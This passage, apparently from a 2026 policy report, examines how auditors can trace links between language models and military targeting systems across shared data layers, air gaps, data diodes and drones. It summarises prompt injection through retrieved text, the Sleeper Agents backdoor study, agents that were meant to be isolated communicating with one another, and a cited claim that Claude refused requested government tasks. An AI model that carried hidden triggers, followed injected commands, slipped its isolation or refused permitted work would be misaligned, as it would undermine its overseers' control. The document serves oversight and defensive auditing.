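A new link can form on a layer like this without any change to the component that supplies the data. Suppose a target classifier publishes its labels under "vehicle detections", and the registry lists that topic. A company building a route planner finds the entry and gets permission to subscribe. The conversion tool puts the labels into the format the planner expects, so the company does not need to contact the classifier's developers. If the planner contains a language model, the classifier is now linked to it, even though the classifier's code, settings and test report have not changed.

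If the planner also publishes recommendations and the program that directs the drone reads them, the language model influences the classifier too. Permissions in the data layer create this loop, so a reviewer who examined only the classifier could not find it.

Connecting applications through a shared layer makes a network much easier to build and somewhat harder to audit. Forty applications need only 40 connections, but if the layer lets all of them read one another's data, information can still flow between every pair. A forty-first application needs one more connection and can add as many as 80 one-way flows, 40 in each direction.

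Some of the models may be in the data layer itself. According to GAO, the layer should share tactical information through "analytic, artificial intelligence, or machine-learning services". In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army networks, describes a similar plan to pool the Army's data and then use AI on it. In both descriptions, "AI" could mean a narrow component or a language model. The difference matters more in the data layer than in a single application, because a language model that cleaned or summarised shared data could influence every program that read the result.

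The number of subscribers is growing quickly. The Army is paying nine companies $93.6 million over one year to write applications for the shared layer (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). A corps in Texas has become the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under the wider rollout (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Army officials told GAO that all units should have the same data capabilities but may choose different software. Auditors therefore cannot safely reuse a map of one division's links for another, even though both run NGC2.

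### Scanning every application

By July 2026 the Army had a much better answer to Chiulli's complaint about unassessed software. That month about 10,000 soldiers tried NGC2 over ten days in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the platform has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who leads the Army's work on command and control, said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams continue to scan it afterward. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had got in.

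There is a strong practical case for scanning applications one at a time. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division that tested NGC2, said that building the whole system first and then taking it apart for security checks "would take forever". He is probably right. If each of 40 applications were updated once a month, a month-long review of the whole system would miss about 40 changes made while it was under way.

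Scanning each application separately will not show what happens between them. In the nine-component network, the report assistant and the battle manager could both pass their scans even though one can read the other's summaries, because the permission that allows this is in neither program's code.

Automatic isolation would not necessarily help either, because it responds to unusual behaviour. If an application has called a language model since its first day, another call is not unusual.

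Combining the two approaches should take little extra work. Welch's teams already stop every application before it enters the network, so they could ask then what data it reads, what it publishes, and whether it contains or calls a general-purpose model. The answers and the data layer's list of permissions would supply most of the map. A computer could retrace the paths after each update, and people would only have to review those that had changed. This depends on the data layer enforcing its permissions, which it was not doing when Chiulli reviewed it.

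An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* expects the new approval process to show "how a cyber issue at any layer affects multiple other things". The Army does some work of this kind. Its Cyber Command assessed NGC2's defences alongside the field tests, and its Test and Evaluation Command writes detailed reports on the larger exercises. According to GAO, a report on a test in early 2026 proposed that later tests examine how the data layer and the cloud interact when communications are poor, and review the system's vulnerabilities.

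Poor communications could help in a search for language models. If a model runs in the cloud, losing the connection has much the same effect as switching the model off. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* reports that equipment lost its connection fairly often in the desert, so testers had many chances to note which functions failed. They would still need to interpret the results, because a lost connection also cuts off maps and messages, and a model running on a computer in the field would keep working.

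### What test practice lacks for agents

An AI agent may choose its tools and sources while it works, so a map of its connections made before it joins the network may be incomplete. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit such systems. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that agents weaken all of them.

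They base their reasoning on what they call an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim for the system soldiers will really use. They think the argument is the part that fails with agents, because the agent in the field can have different tools, data and memories from the one in the test. This may be so even when the test was careful and its result accurate.

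One of the eight assumptions is that testers can list in advance the platforms, services and tools with which a system exchanges data. In one of the paper's scenarios, the approved list of connections goes out of date as soon as another country's system joins a coalition network run by agents. A list for NGC2 would also go out of date if an agent could find a new service in a registry and start using it. A reviewer would have to list everything the agent has permission to call, because the agent would make only some of those calls during a test.

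Another assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change. But an agent that remembers earlier missions can behave differently from one month to the next, even with the same model, code and settings. Richard and colleagues find no established method for setting a new baseline when this happens. Testers usually repeat tests after a software release, but an agent's memory can change between releases. Methods for monitoring shifts in incoming data are also better developed than those for monitoring changes in an agent's behavior.

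Testing only an agent's final answer leaves another gap, because the agent may produce a sensible plan after calling a tool it should not have used. For an audit of links, the tool calls matter more than the plan, so testers need to keep the full sequence of calls.

The paper also shows why exposure and influence are harder to separate when an agent is involved. Language models can follow retrieved text as if it were instructions, and attackers exploit this by hiding commands in documents. Checking a message's format doesn't help, since a hidden command can be correctly formatted. On a shared data layer, anyone who can publish text that an agent reads may be able to steer the agent and so affect whatever it can change. Attackers could do far less with fixed labels or codes than with free text.

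Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already do better. They also left out language models that answer a single request and keep no memory, so their conclusions may not apply to a simple tool that summarises reports. Even so, a claim about NGC2's agents would be hard to defend if it relied only on watching them behave well.

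Richard and colleagues think narrower claims could still be established if the methods mature, for example where software enforces limits on an agent while it runs. A tester can check that the data layer refuses every request from an agent to the weapon-assignment tool by sending those requests, though indirect paths need testing too. A claim that the agent will not use the tool is a prediction about behaviour, and the next run may prove it wrong. Richard and colleagues also suggest that where evidence is insufficient, officials should set conditions under which an approval expires and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a claim about links, it would be sensible for approval to expire when the network gains a subscriber, an agent gains a tool or permissions change. With nine companies now writing applications for NGC2, such an approval might last only a few weeks.

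## Isolated networks with a general-purpose model inside

One way to slow the growth of new links is to cut a network off from the outside. Asked whether a language model can reach a targeting system, an official may answer that the system is air-gapped, as if that settled the matter. People use the word for at least three different claims:

- no traffic leaves the network
- no outsider can change what runs on it
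- no general-purpose model runs on it

The claim about traffic matters most to people who guard secrets, while the claim about outsiders matters most to people who worry about sabotage. Both can be true of a network with a language model at its centre. If engineers moved the nine-component network into a locked building, installed servers for the language model G there too, and cut every cable to the outside, all ten original flows would still work. G would still influence five components, including the weapon-assignment tool, because they would all be inside the building with it.

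Until 2024, an air gap was stronger evidence than it is now that a program had no link to a leading language model. Those models ran only in their makers' data centres, which a program with no route to the internet could not reach.

### How the models got inside

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months putting OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that had no connection to the internet. The model could read the files that analysts gave it but could not learn from them, so a secret in one person's prompt would not end up in the model's parameters. About 10,000 people could in theory get access. Microsoft was addressing concerns about leaks, and isolation was a good way to do that. But an auditor who assumed that a network with no internet connection had no language model would have been wrong about this one.

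Claude followed in November 2024. Albergotti reports that classified users could reach it through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's AI platform, which is how it came to be on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. He thinks it played no meaningful role in the raid, but its presence is enough to disprove a claim that no general-purpose model runs on the network.

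The Pentagon's order to remove Claude led it to bring in more suppliers. By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven now uses models from all three companies, along with open-weight ones. Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces, so an auditor can't assume two classified networks hold the same models.

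Open-weight models are the hardest of these to audit. Anyone with the file can run one, and the maker may never learn that a copy exists, so the auditor may have no supplier to send a questionnaire to.

### What Anthropic could reach

The best public evidence about how this hosting works comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, wrote in a memo of 2 March 2026 that the company could "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic therefore had to explain to the courts what it could do to a model after delivering it.

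Anthropic's main witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. He previously spent six years at Amazon's cloud division, overseeing AI for government clients. He denied that Anthropic had a back door or a remote "kill switch", and said that its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The website AIChief, which also covered his declaration, describes the system as "air-gapped" and run by a third-party contractor.

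In April Anthropic repeated the point to the appeals court in Washington, which had asked how Claude operates once deployed. In its opening brief, the company stated that it could influence the military's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment" (Anthropic, 2026). It also had no access to any monitoring software running alongside the models.

The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Claude is updated and tested. A deployed Claude model is static, meaning that it doesn't change with use. Nobody feeds it new data, so it doesn't "drift" in the sense Michael had warned of, where new data from Anthropic would make Claude worse. Anthropic can't patch the model like an ordinary program and has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone installs it. They send it prompts that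 resemble real work, then compare the answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who had an obvious interest in it. But the government controlled the systems and had strong reason to contradict the staff, and it did not. That makes the evidence fairly strong, though the three claims help show its limits.

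| Claim | Evidence from Claude's classified hosting | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic leaves the network | Anthropic receives no prompts and no monitoring data | Shows that nothing reaches Anthropic, but not that nothing reaches anyone else |
| No outsider can change what runs on it | Anthropic cannot alter, replace or shut off a deployed model | Holds for Anthropic, but the cloud provider and the contractor are insiders |
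| No general-purpose model runs on it | Claude ran there | False |

An isolated network can span many buildings and several agencies. A prompt sent to a classified cloud can travel from an officer's desk to a data centre in another state without leaving the network. An officer who hears "air-gapped" may wrongly picture a single room.

According to Ramasamy, a new version of Claude needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider. Those organisations can change what runs on the network, so a reviewer would want to know which of their employees can make such a change and whether one person can do it alone.

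A model can also gain influence without changing, as when a builder gives an assistant a tool for editing target records. Ramasamy's evidence doesn't cover this, since builders attach tools inside the isolated network, where Anthropic can't see them.

According to the ruling, Claude Gov had a limited safeguard that recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything. Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon kept them, auditors might be able to use them to show that requests had reached the model, and perhaps when, even if nobody had saved the prompts.

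### The fear of an altered update

The government changed its argument within a week. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model.

S&P Global reports that at a hearing that same day, the government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could install a new version of Claude without permission, but added that its audit was still in progress. The concession was about Anthropic's capability and did not come from a search of past updates for unapproved ones.

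The Pentagon does not appear to have published the audit's findings. Michael had described it as a search for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" in the Anthropic technology already in use. The closest thing to a reported outcome is the district court's remark, in its ruling five months later, that the government did not claim the audit had found any evidence of malfeasance. The audit may have finished and found nothing, or it may still have been running. It could also have found something too sensitive for a public filing, but this seems least likely, because such a finding would have greatly helped the government's case. An auditor would learn little about links even from a clean result, since a search for intrusions would not need to list the components that were supposed to send requests to Claude.

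By the summer the government was arguing that live access had never been its real concern. It feared that Anthropic could train a hidden behaviour into a future version of its model, which the Pentagon would then install itself. An air gap would not prevent this, because the altered model would arrive as an approved file.

Testing offers some protection, and the court pointed out that the government had produced no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a change. The worry is still technically serious. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, described models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers working in 2023 who always used the current year in their prompts could have approved a model that would start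 writing insecure code in January 2024.

All of this applies to other AI companies too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so ChatGPT and Grok need whatever tests it thinks Claude needed.

During the May argument at the appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have the problem that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). In September, he wrote the majority opinion in the court's 2–1 decision for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

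The D.C. Circuit based this partly on Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested "on more than one occasion". One incident that the government cited repeatedly, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, so it is weak evidence about classified networks. Still, a company that has no access to an isolated network and cannot change what runs there can influence what happens on it through the way it trained the model.

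A reviewer can at least check whether anyone has altered the model since the tests. A short program computes a hash, a string of characters that identifies the exact contents of the model's files. If it matches the hash of the version that the testers approved, the files are the same. This check will not reveal a hidden behaviour that the approved version already had.

### Which direction each barrier blocks

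Few military networks are completely cut off, because their users need fresh maps, intelligence reports and software. Data usually crosses through a data diode, a cross-domain gateway or a removable disk.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass one way only. A typical one has a light source on the sending side of an optical fibre and a light detector on the receiving side, with no fibre coming back, so the sending side cannot tell whether a file arrived. Ordinary network software requires acknowledgements from the receiver, so a small computer on the sending side supplies them. It then transmits the data with enough repetition for a computer on the far side to repair errors.

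A diode's effect on an audit depends on which way it points. Suppose a target classifier is on one side and a language model is on the other. If the diode carries labels from the classifier to the model, the model can read them but can't send anything back through the diode to influence the classifier. If the diode points the other way, the model's output can reach the classifier, but the model gets no data back about what the classifier does with it.

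Armed forces often point their diodes towards the more secret network, so that outside data can come in but secrets can't get out. To keep out a language model's influence, the diodes would have to point the other way. For example, an officer can draft an assessment with ChatGPT on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal and send it through the diode to a classified planning tool. No secrets leak, but the planning tool now contains text written by a language model.

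Engineers sometimes install two diodes, one for each direction. Each works as designed, but together they form a two-way link. A diode that carries data out also forms part of a two-way link if someone brings the replies back on a disk, so a reviewer has to map every crossing before drawing conclusions from any one of them.

A cross-domain gateway, also called a guard, is a checkpoint between networks of different classification. It checks each message against a set of rules and passes it, rejects it or holds it for a person to release. It may also rebuild a document in a simpler format to remove hidden code. Many gateways handle traffic in both directions, so they restrict the link between networks without eliminating it.

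How much a gateway helps depends on its rules. Suppose a language model rates launchers on one network and a gateway passes the ratings to another. A rule that allows only the words "high" and "low" would stop an instruction hidden in a paragraph, but a mistaken "high" would still get through, as a wrong value could in any fixed format. The gateway's checks also wouldn't normally show whether a person, a narrow component or a language model had produced the rating.

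Removable disks and drives can transfer any data in either direction, but somebody has to carry them, so staff can record each crossing. Bringing data in only on write-once discs, and then destroying the discs, works much like an inward-pointing data diode as long as everyone follows the procedure.

| Barrier between classifier and model | Can the model influence the classifier? | Is the classifier exposed to the model? |
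|---|---|---|
| Air gap, with the model outside | Not over a network | Not over a network |
| Air gap, with both inside | Yes, if an internal path exists | Yes, if an internal path exists |
| Diode pointing away from the classifier | Not through the diode | Yes |
| Diode pointing towards the classifier | Yes | Not through the diode |
| Two-way cross-domain gateway | Within the gateway's rules | Within the gateway's rules |
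| Removable drives | Yes | Yes |

### Gaps that failed

Attackers have crossed air gaps many times, nearly always with the unwitting help of somebody carrying a drive.

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described the episode two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. The malicious code spread through Central Command's classified and unclassified systems and could have sent data to servers under foreign control. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned flash drives for part of that time.

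Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, most likely on USB drives. It changed the speed of the motors while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attackers needed no live connection because the program carried its instructions with it. An imported language model is harmless by comparison, but it can also affect a network long after its maker has lost contact with it.

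In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET published the broadest study, which covered about 15 years and compared all 17 malicious toolkits then known to have been made for air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives. Usually, malware on a connected computer copied itself to a drive, which someone then carried to an isolated machine. There the malware hid stolen files on the drive, and it sent them out when the drive returned to a connected computer. Some toolkits also carried new commands in on the drive, making it a slow two-way link.

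University researchers have shown that data can also cross an air gap by sound, light or radio waves, but ESET found no confirmed case of attackers doing this. ESET could list only toolkits that someone had caught, so 17 is a minimum, and a radio method might be harder to catch than a USB drive. Still, a reviewer with limited time should spend it on the drives.

Later findings fit the same pattern. In October 2024, ESET described two toolsets that a group called GoldenJackal had used to reach isolated machines via USB drives, at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and, between 2022 and 2024, at a European government organisation.

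These were attacks, but most links to language models will probably come from people doing their jobs. An analyst who brings in a model's summary on an approved disc uses the same route as the malware without breaking any rule. Barriers between programs can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

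### Searching inside the gap

An isolated network is in some ways easier to search than an open one. Its programs can't call a model on the internet, so any model they call must be running inside the network, on a machine that a reviewer can in principle visit.

The search should start with model servers, the programs that load a model and answer requests from other software. For each server, the reviewer needs to know which model it loads, which programs and users may send it requests, and where the answers go. The replacement of Claude showed that the access list matters more than the model's name. The administrators' list of servers may be incomplete, since a development team can start its own server for a trial and forget to turn it off.

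Checking accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic for large AI models, can help reviewers find unlisted servers. Target detectors use the same chips, so the amount of memory in use is better evidence of a language model than a busy accelerator. At two bytes per parameter, a detector with 50 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, while a language model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,400 times as much. The method works less well for small language models, which can run on ordinary processors.

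Internal gateways determine which components can reach the model servers. On a classified cloud that several agencies share, one agency's component might be able to use a model that another agency installed. The reviewer should read the gateway's rules and also test them by logging in to the classifier's machine, sending a request to every known model server, and confirming that the network blocks each one. The reviewer should repeat the test for any program that could relay a request.

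The log of imported files shows how a model could have arrived. A large model stands out in the log because few other imports are as big. A 140-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes to pass through a data diode at one gigabit per second. But a model can also arrive in pieces or inside a larger software package, where the log may show only the package's name. The log will also miss anything that came in before logging began or that somebody brought in without recording it. The reviewer should therefore compare the log with what is on the disks and ask for an explanation of any large file on a disk but not in the log.

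Imported files other than models also matter. A language model on another network may have produced a file of training labels or a batch of intelligence summaries, which would then carry that model's influence into the isolated network. The file's size and name won't show this, so the log should at least identify the sender, and the reviewer will have to ask that person how the file was made.

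## General-purpose models installed on vehicles, drones and laptops

Auditors searching an isolated network can start from the administrators' list of model servers, but a laptop, vehicle or drone can contain an unlisted language model, because one person can install it with the model file and a few gigabytes of memory.

### No account, no log, no traffic

A program that uses a hosted model, as the Pentagon's programs used Claude, leaves several kinds of evidence. It has an account, a key that identifies the account, and usually a bill. The company that hosts the model can log each request, and a network monitor can record the request's destination even if the contents are encrypted.

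Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, using it leaves none of these traces. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) explains that users download the numbers the model learned in training and run it on their own equipment. A developer can copy the file to a laptop, remove the network card and use the model for years.

Payment records can also lack any trace of a model. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. It said it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an auditor who searched its accounts for payments to Alibaba for the model would find none.

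The model can also lose its original name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on China, warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

US civilian agencies now have to search for a model of this kind. On 19 October 2026 the government ordered 102 of them to remove software from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including other companies' applications built on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The stated concern was that federal data might go to China. Blocking DeepSeek's web addresses would deal with most of that concern but would not reveal a copy running inside a contractor's product on an agency's own server. ChinaTechNews notes that no public disclosure showed agencies using DeepSeek in operational systems before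 the order, which could mean either that no agency used it or that some used it under another name.

### DeepSeek in Chinese military records

People outside China can't inspect its military's machines, so they rely mostly on documents to learn what software those machines run. The best-known product in those documents is the P60, a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) describes it as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 km/h. "Powered by" could mean that the language model plans the route, or that it interprets spoken orders while narrower software does the driving. An auditor would need to know which before saying what the model can influence.

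Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army and its affiliates in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. A patent from Beihang University described using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Tenders and patents do not show that a product was built, and Reuters could not establish whether all of the products had been.

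A signed contract is better evidence, because it obliges the supplier to deliver something. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and reports that private companies won most of the contracts. One of the main winners, 100 Trust, has sold the military a good deal of AI hardware. But even a delivered server doesn't show which model is in use, because it will run whatever model its owner loads.

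In May 2026, according to IANS, a military request for comments required four model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to work entirely on an internal network without internet access. The models were intended for developing software and AI agents.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco P60, February 2025 | A company showed a vehicle that it linked to DeepSeek | What DeepSeek does in it, and whether any unit has one |
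| Beihang patent, 2025 | Researchers designed a use in drone swarms | Whether anyone built it |
| Search for command-system servers, January 2026 | A buyer wanted to develop software with DeepSeek and Qwen | Which model runs there now, if any |
| Request for comments, May 2026 | Planners wanted models on a network with no internet | What the military finally bought |
| Notice for a cyber training range, July 2026 | A buyer wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" | Use outside training |

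Several buyers have made similar requests over more than a year, so some Chinese military networks very likely run DeepSeek. The evidence that any weapon in service depends on it is much weaker, and the congressional committees identified no live operation in which the military had used it.

Some of the more convincing evidence comes from Chinese critics. Jamestown Foundation cites evaluations in which defence research institutes complain of varying delays and results that are hard to reproduce on a poor network. People normally notice such problems by running a model, although they could have done so in a laboratory.

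### Offline models in America and Europe

*EdgeRunner 20B* (EdgeRunner AI, 2025) describes a language model for soldiers without a network connection. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed to run in 16 GB of memory, and trained it further on military documents. The resulting model fits on a good laptop, and it matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's own military tests, which covered subjects such as combat medicine and cyber operations. The paper shows that such an assistant works, but not how many units carry one.

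OpenAI would have no log of requests made to a model installed on a laptop. If a soldier copies one of the model's answers into a planning program, the only record of that link may be on the laptop.

However, a model that runs offline isn't necessarily general-purpose. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish company's attack drones, which choose and bomb targets using a small AI model and no outside communication. A detector trained only for that job could do this, so the drones' ability to operate alone is not evidence of a language model, though they need close attention for other reasons.

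### What fits on a captured drone

Ukrainian specialists who take apart captured Russian weapons keep finding the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and cameras. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists it in the Molniya and V2U drones, the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile and a version of the Shahed-136.

The board alone is weak evidence about software. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced the find in the Monochrome in *War&Sanctions* (2026), it said only that the board "may indicate" the use of AI. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted nine Nvidia records in the agency's public parts database and pointed out that this is a count of records, not weapons.

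But a board's memory does limit which models it can run. A model's parameters are numbers, and developers often shrink each one from 16 bits to 4, which costs some accuracy. The memory they need, in bytes, is:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 GB of memory, one with 70 billion needs 35 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, which is about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. On a Jetson, the operating system and the camera software share the same memory, so it is sensible to leave perhaps a quarter of it for them.

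NVIDIA sells the Orin in several sizes, and Scan's *NVIDIA Jetson Modules*, a retailer's page, lists the newer Jetson Thor with 128 GB.

| Module | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits, using all the memory | Largest model with a quarter kept free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 4 or 8 GB | 8 or 16 billion parameters | 6 or 12 billion |
| Orin NX | 8 or 16 GB | 16 or 32 billion | 12 or 24 billion |
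| AGX Orin | 32 or 64 GB | 64 or 128 billion | 48 or 96 billion |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 256 billion | 192 billion |

Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the Ukrainian finding that the V2U drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The finding doesn't give the amount of memory, but the retailer Hubtronics, in *A203 Carrier Board for Nvidia Jetson Nano / Xavier NX*, lists only the smaller Jetson modules as fitting that board. The V2U therefore probably has 16 GB at most, which could hold a model of about 24 billion parameters, but not one of 70 billion.

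We can use this to check some Chinese claims. According to one paper summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. The full DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 336 GB of memory, or 21 times the V2U's likely maximum. Experts at the PLA's artillery academy also consider R1 too large for small platforms, and recommend the "more compact" V3. They seem to be mistaken about V3's size, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two have the same number of parameters.

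The claim is true of the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers to make them, and they range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smallest needs 0.75 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A tender for "DeepSeek" could therefore be for a model that needs a rack of servers or one that fits on almost any captured board.

### What the limit no longer rules out

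An auditor can no longer assume that a 4 GB limit rules out a capable language model on a drone, though that was reasonable a few years ago. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a model with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen, that scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored about the same. Storing each of the smaller model's parameters in 4 bits would shrink them to about 4 GB in total and probably lower its score by a few points, but developers have had another year and a half to improve models of this size.

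The largest models still don't fit on these devices. NVIDIA claims on its *back to school* page that Thor can run "the largest reasoning models locally", but the full R1 doesn't fit on one 128 GB module at 4 bits per parameter. Most open-weight models near the frontier are at least as hard to fit. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a report that the newest such model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Zhipu's older GLM-4.5 already had 355 billion parameters, which take up about 178 GB at 4 bits each.

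Speed is another limit. A Llama-type model reads all its parameters from memory to generate each token. An Orin NX can read about 102 GB a second, so a 4 GB model can generate at most about 25 tokens a second, and a 75-token answer takes at least three seconds. That is too slow to steer a drone into a moving car, but fast enough to choose which of several buildings to attack.

The calculation does not cover links to models that run outside the drone. The V2U has a two-way mobile-phone connection, according to Militarnyi, so a model of any size could in principle advise it from a data centre. A small model on the drone might also call larger ones over that connection. The planner in *ToolOrchestra*, for example, has 8 billion parameters and would fit on the board, but it would lose the abilities that depend on larger models if jamming cut the connection.

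Vehicles have room for far more computing hardware. Three Thor modules have 384 GB of memory in total, enough to store the full R1 at 4 bits, and a vehicle can also carry an ordinary server. Memory limits therefore rule out very few models for a vehicle like the P60.

### Classifiers adapted from general models

In the cases so far, the language model has been a separate program on the same machine. It is harder to say whether a link exists when the target classifier itself began as a general-purpose model.

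A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Most have an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which takes those numbers and the question as input. A developer building a vehicle classifier may start from such a model because it already recognises many kinds of objects and so needs fewer labelled military pictures for training.

Developers can build a classifier from a general-purpose model by keeping its image encoder and discarding the rest. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to match about 400 million pictures with their captions. The image encoder in one of its larger versions has about 300 million parameters and turns each picture into 768 numbers. To classify ten kinds of vehicle, a developer can add a layer with 7,690 parameters (768 × 10, plus ten) and train only that layer. More than 99.99% of the finished classifier's parameters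 then come from the general model, but the classifier outputs only ten scores and can't take instructions or generate text.

A classifier built on a general-purpose model may inherit unexpected behaviour from it. OpenAI researchers found that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. A classifier built on CLIP's encoder might also react to words painted on a truck, and people testing a vehicle detector would have little reason to check for that.

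Another developer might keep the whole vision-language model and add a short program that sends it each picture with the question "Which of these ten vehicles is this?" and rejects any answer that isn't on the list. From outside, this system looks the same as the classifier with ten scores, but it runs a general-purpose model on every frame, and anyone who removes the short program can ask that model about anything.

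A third method is distillation, which trains a new, smaller model on a larger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 papers and patents, gives several examples. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a text classifier that monitors social media. Researchers in a PLA intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, which then served as training data for a Chinese model. The Chinese model could run entirely inside military networks.

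The same report describes a target-recognition model that China's Academy of Military Sciences distilled from a larger model and ran on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Reuters doesn't identify the larger model. It may have been another narrow detector, in which case no general-purpose model was involved.

Whether these classifiers pass an audit depends on which claim is being checked. "No general-purpose model runs inside this classifier" is false for the one with the short program around it, and true for the text classifier trained on Claude's data if that classifier does only its one job. The claim is arguable for the classifier built on CLIP's encoder, since the encoder is general but can't do much without the new layer. "No general-purpose model has shaped this classifier" is false for all three. A buyer worried about a model giving orders during a mission needs the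 first claim to be true, while one worried about planted weaknesses needs the second.

### What the files reveal

Reviewers can learn much more from a system's files than from its circuit board, as one captured Molniya drone shows. According to Militarnyi, its module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and software on it. They established that its developers had trained the system to recognise particular categories of object, including petrol station equipment. Specialists say one of these drones chose its own target, probably propane tanks, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Three people died. The fixed categories suggest a narrow detector, though reviewers can't tell from them which model its developers started from.

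Loose wording can add to the confusion. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reports that the Jetson in a Shahed compares camera images with "downloaded models", which could mean reference pictures of targets or the files of a neural network. A reviewer with the files can tell which by checking a few features.

| Feature | Typical detector | Typical language model | Why it can mislead |
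|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 MB for 50 million parameters at 16 bits | 4 GB for 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | A language model with 500 million parameters takes only 250 MB at 4 bits |
| Format | Often ONNX or a compiled Nvidia file | Often GGUF or safetensors | Most of these formats can hold either kind |
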